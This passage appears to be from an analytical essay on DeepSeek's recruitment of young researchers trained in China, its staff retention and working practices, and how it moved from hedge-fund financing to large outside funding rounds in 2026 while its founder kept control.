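More than half of the authors thus appear to have spent their whole careers in China, which broadly supports Liang's account. Of the 49 with American affiliations in the first study, 31 had them for only a year.

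His statement that nobody on the V2 team had returned from abroad seems less accurate, at least at first sight. Zegart and Johnston identified 31 people who had signed all five papers, including the one on V2. OpenAlex had affiliations for 28 of them, 14 of whom had spent part of their careers outside China.

But there is good reason to distrust the data. Liang is one of the 31, and his record shows him moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although Waves described his background as entirely Chinese. The catalogue also lists DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and ORCID, the body that issues identification numbers to researchers. It has probably merged the records of some DeepSeek staff with those of other people of the same name, which is easy to do when Chinese names are written in Latin letters.

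Such mergers add foreign affiliations, so the true share of purely Chinese careers may well be above 55 per cent. But a catalogue of publications also misses foreign degrees held by people who published nothing while abroad, which inflates the share. Whichever error is larger, Liang's claim about V2 remains unproven.

In the update, only 10 of the 31 people who signed every paper had purely Chinese records, down from 14. Anyone who signed all seven papers also signed the first five, so these should be the same people. Four of them are unlikely to have moved abroad while still writing DeepSeek's papers, so the drop more likely reflects a change in the database.

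Zegart and Johnston also disputed the idea that DeepSeek's researchers were inexperienced. The median DeepSeek author had an h-index of 7, meaning seven papers with at least seven citations each, compared with 6 among the 265 authors listed in OpenAI's o1 report. DeepSeek's median citation count was lower, at 249 against 338. These figures don't measure age or years of employment, and a good fifth-year doctoral student could match them. They also date from February 2025, by which time other researchers had been citing DeepSeek's own papers for up to a year. The DeepSeek authors were probably young academics with respectable records, which fits Liang's description well enough but not the popular story of untested beginners.

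The 49 authors with American affiliations had a higher median, 565 citations, which Zegart and Johnston took as a sign that American institutions were training some of China's best people. They may be right, but some of this pattern could come from profiles that mistakenly merge two people, since a merged profile will tend to have more citations and more countries than either person's own.

The researchers "trained in China" also came from a narrower set of institutions than the phrase suggests. Peking University accounted for 20 authors, Tsinghua for 16, Sun Yat-sen and Nanjing for 10 each, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has many institutes, for 53. In the full Chinese text of the May 2026 transcript on Gelonghui, an investment site, Liang calls his staff a random group of ordinary people and says he did not attend the very top university himself. He went to Zhejiang University,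 which is among the most selective in the country. DeepSeek is good evidence that China's best universities produce people who can work at the frontier, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the system.

Liang's hope of training top researchers at home also depends on chips. In the transcript he says that about half of the most able Chinese stay in China, and that who goes abroad is fairly random. He adds that those who stay can run fewer experiments and so fall behind in skill.

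### Students at the other laboratories

In 2024, Waves presented DeepSeek's hiring as unusual because many Chinese AI companies were obsessed with recruiting from overseas. By 2026, hiring students was normal. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, visited Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba's Qwen team and several other labs that spring. He reports in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that a large proportion of the core contributors at all of them were still students. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships.

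The newsletter Interconnected (2026) published another account of the trip, by a writer who also met DeepSeek researchers. Many of the researchers were doctoral students in their mid-twenties on one- or two-year internships, and they had the same access to data and computing power as full-time employees. Most came from Chinese universities and had never studied abroad. The laboratories explained that the field was too new for seniority to count for much, which is close to what Liang had said in 2023. Professors were willing to lend their students because universities had too few chips for them to test their ideas.

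Most of the leading laboratories hire young researchers trained in China, so this practice can't explain what sets DeepSeek apart. Lambert found that the other laboratories also had plenty of clever students, yet they all respected DeepSeek for having the best research taste. Other companies may have copied DeepSeek's hiring, or the shortage of chips at universities may have pushed them all towards it. Companies also still recruit from abroad, as Yao Shunyu's move to Tencent shows.

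His explanation of why students are useful fits poorly with Liang's account of DeepSeek as a break with imitation, because the strengths he describes are those of a very good imitator. He calls the Chinese laboratories ideal "fast-followers". In his view, students will do dull work that improves the final model, have less ego invested in their own ideas, and are well suited to problems that someone elsewhere has already shown can be solved. Some of the laboratories' leaders told him they wanted a more ambitious research culture, but others doubted it would come soon because China would first have to redesign its education and incentives.

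These are impressions from short visits. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by another member of the group, warns that the hosts were trying hard to make a good impression. An employee of one of the laboratories commented on Lambert's article that the labs were more tribal than he thought and had probably hidden this from him. The impression the students made would have been harder to stage, and two of the travellers describe them similarly.

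### Keeping the people it trained

Liang tells investors in the transcript that a stable team is DeepSeek's greatest core interest, and perhaps its only one. He says the company will certainly achieve AGI if everyone stays, and that departures are its biggest risk. This seems to conflict with the idea that experience counts for little, which implies that losing experienced staff shouldn't matter much. At the same meeting, in The Low Down's translation, he says that the shortage of AI talent is temporary and that training people is fast. He compares the shortage with past ones of web developers and pilots.

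Liang can hold both views if he discounts only experience gained elsewhere. In 2024 he said that DeepSeek's value lay in the know-how its people built up together. Someone who joined as a new graduate in 2023 had spent three years building that know-how by 2026, and a competitor could hire that person away.

Digital Today reports that 2 of the 18 core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 had left by the release of V4 in April 2026. Guo Daya had gone to ByteDance, and Zhang Haowei's destination was unknown. Guo was a serious loss because DeepSeek had named only four people, Guo among them, as core contributors to both R1 and its 2024 coding model. Luo Fuli, who had signed all five of the papers in the first Hoover study, announced in November 2025 that she had joined Xiaomi. She was not one of the 18, so that count understates the departures. Still, 16 of the 18 stayed for more than a year while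 China's largest technology companies competed for AI researchers. The research and engineering staff grew from 212 to 270 between early December 2025 and the release of V4.

Liang said DeepSeek had always lost fewer people than its competitors, though he gave no figures. He thought share options from the 2026 financing had greatly reduced the risk of employees leaving, and that if the oldest and most important ones stayed, most of the others would too. In 2024 he had said his researchers often cared more about research than money. That may still be true, but he was now also relying on share options to keep them.

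### Half the time unassigned

In the transcript Liang wants assigned work, which he calls "proper business" (正事), to take up no more than half of anyone's time. It includes anything that needs the whole company, such as releasing V4. In the other half people work on what they like, without targets, as long as DeepSeek has the computing power to support it, a condition he had not mentioned in 2024. Research on continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after training, needs ideas more than chips, so anyone can try it, and nobody knows who will succeed.

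Liang also says that staff don't generally work overtime, because research needs a relaxed environment and DeepSeek takes on few projects. Royle (2026), in *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't*, contrasts this with the industry's habit of working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. He was speaking to investors, not to his staff as Royle reports, and investors were less able than staff to check the claim. Interconnected's writer met researchers working through a national holiday, but didn't say at which laboratories.

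Liang also said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, or preparing the examples a model learns from. This makes it harder to picture them with half the week free. For V2, the company had credited 31 people with data annotation, nearly all of them separate from the research and engineering staff. Liang explained that high-quality labelling costs as much in China as in America, and that Chinese companies had been doing it seriously for only about six months. Lambert found that researchers at other laboratories also made their own training material, because what they could buy was poor.

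The two remarks are compatible if labelling counts as assigned work. If half of the core researchers spent half their time on it, labelling would take a quarter of the group's time. That would still be a large share for a company whose advantage is supposed to come from letting such people follow their curiosity.

When an investor asked whether Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory, was a model for DeepSeek, Liang said DeepSeek had no model and had worked out each step from its own circumstances. The next step was fairly conventional, however, since he said DeepSeek would have to divide into departments, some with a fairly strict hierarchy and others still loose and flat. He had already begun the change because many things could not move forward without it.

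## Hedge-fund money and freedom from commercial pressure

Letting researchers spend half their time on whatever interests them is expensive, and until 2026 Liang and his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for it. "Freedom from commercial pressure" can mean having no investors waiting to sell their shares, not needing revenue, or being able to spend as much as the research requires. High-Flyer kept DeepSeek free of impatient investors and, for about three years, let it operate with almost no revenue. But it could not pay for unlimited computing power, which seems to be the main reason Liang turned to outside investors in 2026.

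### What the fund could afford

According to Xu's *从梁文锋到王琛*, High-Flyer stopped accepting new money after its assets passed 100 billion yuan in 2021, and in early 2025 it still had no plans to reopen. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang's funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026) put its assets at more than 70 billion yuan in January 2026, after an average return of 56.6 per cent in 2025. 东方财富网's *最新出炉！2026三季度百亿量化私募管理规模一览* (2026), a ranking of Chinese funds, puts them at 80 to 90 billion yuan at the end of September. Xu reports a higher estimate for July, up to about 140 billion yuan, which may include High-Flyer's own capital and affiliated funds.

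Aigazine's *DeepSeek founder's hedge fund delivers 57% returns* estimates that High-Flyer earns more than $700 million a year, assuming that it charges 1 per cent of assets and 20 per cent of profits. This is plausible for 2025. With a 57 per cent return and no money added or withdrawn, funds that ended the year with 70 billion yuan would have started with about 45 billion and gained 25 billion. High-Flyer would have earned 5 billion yuan from its share of profits and about half a billion from the management fee, or nearly $800 million in total before costs and tax. The true figure could be higher if, as outsiders have long believed, much of the money is High-Flyer's own, because it keeps the whole gain on that money.

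DeepSeek lost 935 million yuan in 2025, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven-month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan, report says* (2026), citing The Information. High-Flyer could have covered that loss several times over, although a year's loss includes only part of the price of any chips bought that year.

The income is far from steady, however. Li (2026) reported in *梁文锋旗下幻方量化，多只产品年内收益转负，9只产品7月跌幅超过20%* that all nine High-Flyer funds with published results fell by more than 20 per cent in July 2026, and that eight were then down for the year. A manager earns little or nothing in performance fees from funds that lose money. High-Flyer set DeepSeek no deadline for a return, but a laboratory funded only by trading profits would have had to plan for such months.

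### Chips bought before the ban

High-Flyer also provided chips that DeepSeek could not have bought later. According to Yu's 2023 interview, High-Flyer's first computing cluster, Firefly I, had 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan. Firefly II, two years later, had about 10,000 A100s and cost 1 billion yuan.

Liang said a few cards would have been enough if High-Flyer had only wanted to invest. He compared the cluster to a piano that a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play it. Few chief executives could justify spending a billion yuan to their shareholders that way. Liang also defended the purchase on practical grounds, saying that electricity and maintenance cost only about 1 per cent of the hardware's price each year and that old Nvidia cards sold well second-hand.

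In October 2022 the American government restricted exports of the A100 to China. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections between chips, until the government restricted those too a year later. A competitor starting in 2023 with the same billion yuan therefore could not legally have built Firefly II. By the time Liang told Yu that computing power and a team of engineers already gave him half of what he needed, the computing power was worth more than High-Flyer had paid for it.

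The early purchases don't account for everything DeepSeek did later. It trained V3 on H800s, which did not exist when High-Flyer built Firefly II. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst quoted by ChinaTalk, guessed that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, a generation that includes the H800. DeepSeek has not confirmed this. At an assumed $20,000 each, 50,000 GPUs would cost $1 billion, about seven times as much as Firefly II.

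### What the $5.6 million leaves out

The best-known figure about DeepSeek's finances, $5.576 million, makes its need for money look small. In the technical report on V3, DeepSeek's researchers calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It covers the main training run, the extension to longer texts and the final tuning. The researchers said it excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of building a cluster.

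A report carried by ThePrint says DeepSeek claimed to have spent less than $6 million on chips, which confuses the cost of renting chips with the cost of buying them. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which would cost about $41 million at $20,000 each. Its 2025 loss of roughly $130 million is a better guide to its annual costs, and is more than twenty times the $6 million figure for V3.

The omission matters because Liang's argument depends on the difference between cheap replication and costly research. The $5.6 million is the price of one successful run by people who already knew what to do. It excludes the months a team spent getting MLA to work and any ideas that failed. High-Flyer's willingness to pay for this work set DeepSeek apart from a company that merely trained models cheaply.

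### Liang had looked for investors before

DeepSeek's independence in 2023 was partly a result of investors' reluctance, and Liang's interviews don't support the usual account that it rejected outside capital on principle until 2026. In 2023 he called High-Flyer "one of our funders" and said he was talking to others. He had found venture capitalists wary of research because they needed to sell their stakes eventually and wanted products soon, so a laboratory that put research first would struggle to get money from them. He said High-Flyer had a sufficient research budget and could also redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year.

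In 2024 Liang told Waves that he had no plans to raise money "in the short term". ChinaTalk's introduction to the interview shortens this to "no plans to fundraise", which sounds permanent. Liang also argued that more investment doesn't necessarily produce more innovation, since otherwise the large companies would have monopolised it.

DeepSeek did charge customers to use its models. Liang's rule was neither to subsidise customers nor to make exorbitant profits, so V2 was priced slightly above cost. Waves went further and called DeepSeek profitable, but a margin on each token sold does not pay for research. The Standard reported revenue of 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times the 2025 figure, which implies that DeepSeek earned only about 48 million yuan in 2025.

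Liang refused outside investment once investors were eager, a choice he apparently did not have in 2023. GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment* cites a Wall Street Journal report that he was turning investors away and hesitated to take money that might change DeepSeek's policy of free, open models.

### Why he changed course

Reuters reported in May 2026 that DeepSeek wanted outside money for computing power and better employee benefits. The Information traced the decision to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability that Anthropic had released in April only to selected organisations.

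DeepSeek held its first funding round because its needs had outgrown even a very successful hedge fund. High-Flyer's troubles can't have been the cause, because the round closed in June, after the fund's excellent 2025 and before its terrible July. The round brought in about 51 billion yuan, about nine times the fees High-Flyer might have earned in 2025 and more than fifty times that year's loss of 935 million yuan, which is too much to have been raised just to cover the loss. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reports that DeepSeek is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia and that computing power was the priority for its second round too.

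The other reason for outside investment was staff benefits. Shares are hard to price while a founder and his fund own the whole company. An outside investment sets a price, so employees can see what their options might be worth.

In the May transcript, as The Low Down translates it, Liang says DeepSeek doesn't have enough capital to do as much high-quality data labelling as American laboratories. In another answer, he says it has enough to expand labelling as fast as possible and that time is the constraint. The two remarks are hard to reconcile, but the first differs sharply from his 2024 statement that money had never been the problem.

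### Two rounds in five months

Liang invested the most in the first round, about 20 billion yuan. 金融界's *消息称DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026) lists the other contributions. The internet company Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com and two investment firms, Monolith and IDG Capital, put in about 3 billion each, and two smaller investors put in 1.5 billion each. The state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund added 980 million.

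Most of these figures come from unnamed sources, but a public filing provides some evidence for the price. Anhui Korrun, a Chinese luggage maker, disclosed that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265 per cent of DeepSeek. That implies the whole company is worth 351 billion yuan, or about $52 billion. Reuters cautions that Korrun didn't disclose in the filing what kind of shares the fund bought, so other investors may have paid a different price.

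DeepSeek began a second funding round within weeks. Fan and Li reported that it was seeking at least 10 billion yuan when the transcript leaked in July, and that it told some investors who had expected to sign within days that the deal was on hold. The leak doesn't seem to have deterred investors. By 5 August the talks had resumed with a target of 50 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026). In October Bloomberg reported a round of 100 billion yuan, though Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports DeepSeek Round at 100 Billion Yuan, About Twice June Raise* (2026).

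金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026), citing The Information, puts the final second-round amount at 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors. DeepSeek has not announced a figure. But Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), which examined company registration records in November, reports that the second-round investors' holding company owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, a stake worth about 106 billion yuan at the reported valuation.

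| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | about 51 billion yuan | about 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | 351 to 400 billion yuan | about 615.5 billion yuan |
| Tencent | about 10 billion yuan | about 10 billion yuan |
| CATL and affiliates | about 5 billion yuan | about 10 billion yuan |
| Share from state-linked investors | 2% | about 27% |

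DeepSeek may later list its shares on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that DeepSeek hired CITIC Securities in September to prepare the listing. DeepSeek reportedly intended to begin the formal process in 2026 but had not settled the date, size or valuation. An affiliate of CITIC Securities then invested in the second funding round.

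### Earning a living

Liang still pledged to put AGI research first when he raised money. Jiang and Chen's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* cites a source who heard him tell investors that DeepSeek would do anything that made its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else.

In 2023, Liang said he probably couldn't find a business reason for DeepSeek, but in the transcript he describes a commercial obligation. Asked about Bell Labs, he says that DeepSeek, unlike Bell Labs, explicitly needs to commercialise its work. He says DeepSeek is a company and has to survive, and that the government won't give him a cent. The state fund invested about 980 million yuan the following month, though it received shares in return. He hopes for a few hundred million dollars of business revenue in 2026 and thinks that, if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could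 support itself by selling access to its models, even as a listed company.

When an investor asked in 2026 how he would balance research against the capital markets, Liang answered that DeepSeek could do both, saying "we want it all". In 2024 Waves had praised DeepSeek as the only one of China's seven large-model start-ups to have given up wanting it all, by which it meant building both models and applications. Liang's ambition in 2026 was different, but he was no longer offering investors the pure research laboratory that Waves had described.

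His hopes for revenue had some basis. In July, according to The Information, sales were running at an annual rate of $400 million to $500 million. DeepSeek took in only about $70 million from January to July, so most of the growth must have been very recent. After direct costs, it kept 82.9 per cent of its revenue from model access and 44.6 per cent of its revenue overall. Although sales had grown tenfold, it still lost 715 million yuan in those seven months, or about 102 million a month, up from 78 million a month in 2025.

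Yicai Global observes that the market now wants commercial results to match the investment. Liang answers the charge that seeking investment contradicts his idealism by telling investors that many great companies pursued something besides profit and did better business because of it. He also warns them that model companies will not earn windfall profits, which is unusual for someone seeking investment. His search for capital conflicts more sharply with his 2024 claim that Chinese companies lacked confidence more than money. He could say that partly because his own laboratory already had a rich owner and a stock of chips.

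Some critics also object to where the original money came from. Xu mentions a continuing dispute in China over how often quantitative funds trade and how they affect the market. Small investors have long complained that such funds profit at their expense, and one investor can beat the market only if others fall short of it. Xu also says that accounts linked to Liang bought 175 million yuan of shares in the memory-chip maker CXMT when it listed, and were up by nearly a billion yuan at the first day's highest price. CXMT later invested in DeepSeek. None of this makes the research less original, but it is somewhat at odds with Liang's complaint that Chinese business had cared only about making money. Yu's introduction calls quantitative trading an import from America, so profits from an imitated business funded DeepSeek's attempt at original research.

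### How much independence Liang kept

Liang prepared for the first round by raising his direct stake from 1 to 34 per cent in April, as DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* reports from registration records. According to Digital Today, major decisions in a Chinese company need two-thirds of the votes, so 34 per cent is enough to block them.

The terms of the round protected him further. Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026), citing The Information, reports that investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, received no voting rights, and could not sell for five years. Only the state AI fund invested directly, with voting rights and the freedom to sell. If the report is right, nearly all the other investors gave Liang what he had said in 2023 venture capitalists would not.

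The second round may have weakened Liang's direct veto. His registered capital was 5.1 million yuan in April, and the company's total has since risen to 19.9 million. Unless he has put in more capital, his direct stake is now about 26 per cent, less than the third he needs to block a decision alone. He still has the votes of the first-round partnership, and High-Flyer owned DeepSeek before the financing, so he is very unlikely to have lost control. The terms for the second-round investors are not public.

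Investors can also exert pressure without votes. Tencent develops competing models, and the second round brought in the chipmaker SMIC and the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom. All of them may want more from DeepSeek than a rising share price. State-linked investors supplied roughly 28 billion yuan of the second round. Liang could outvote them but might still find it hard to refuse them, particularly if DeepSeek needs official approval for a listing or a supply of Chinese chips.

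Liang's employees may put more pressure on him than his investors do. 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters source who said Liang wanted money from a listing to offer core researchers better share incentives, because ByteDance and Xiaomi were trying to hire them. Researchers who hold options will eventually want to sell their shares, and a listing is the obvious way to let them. So although Liang is still mostly free from outside investors who need an exit, his own staff now have a reason to want one.
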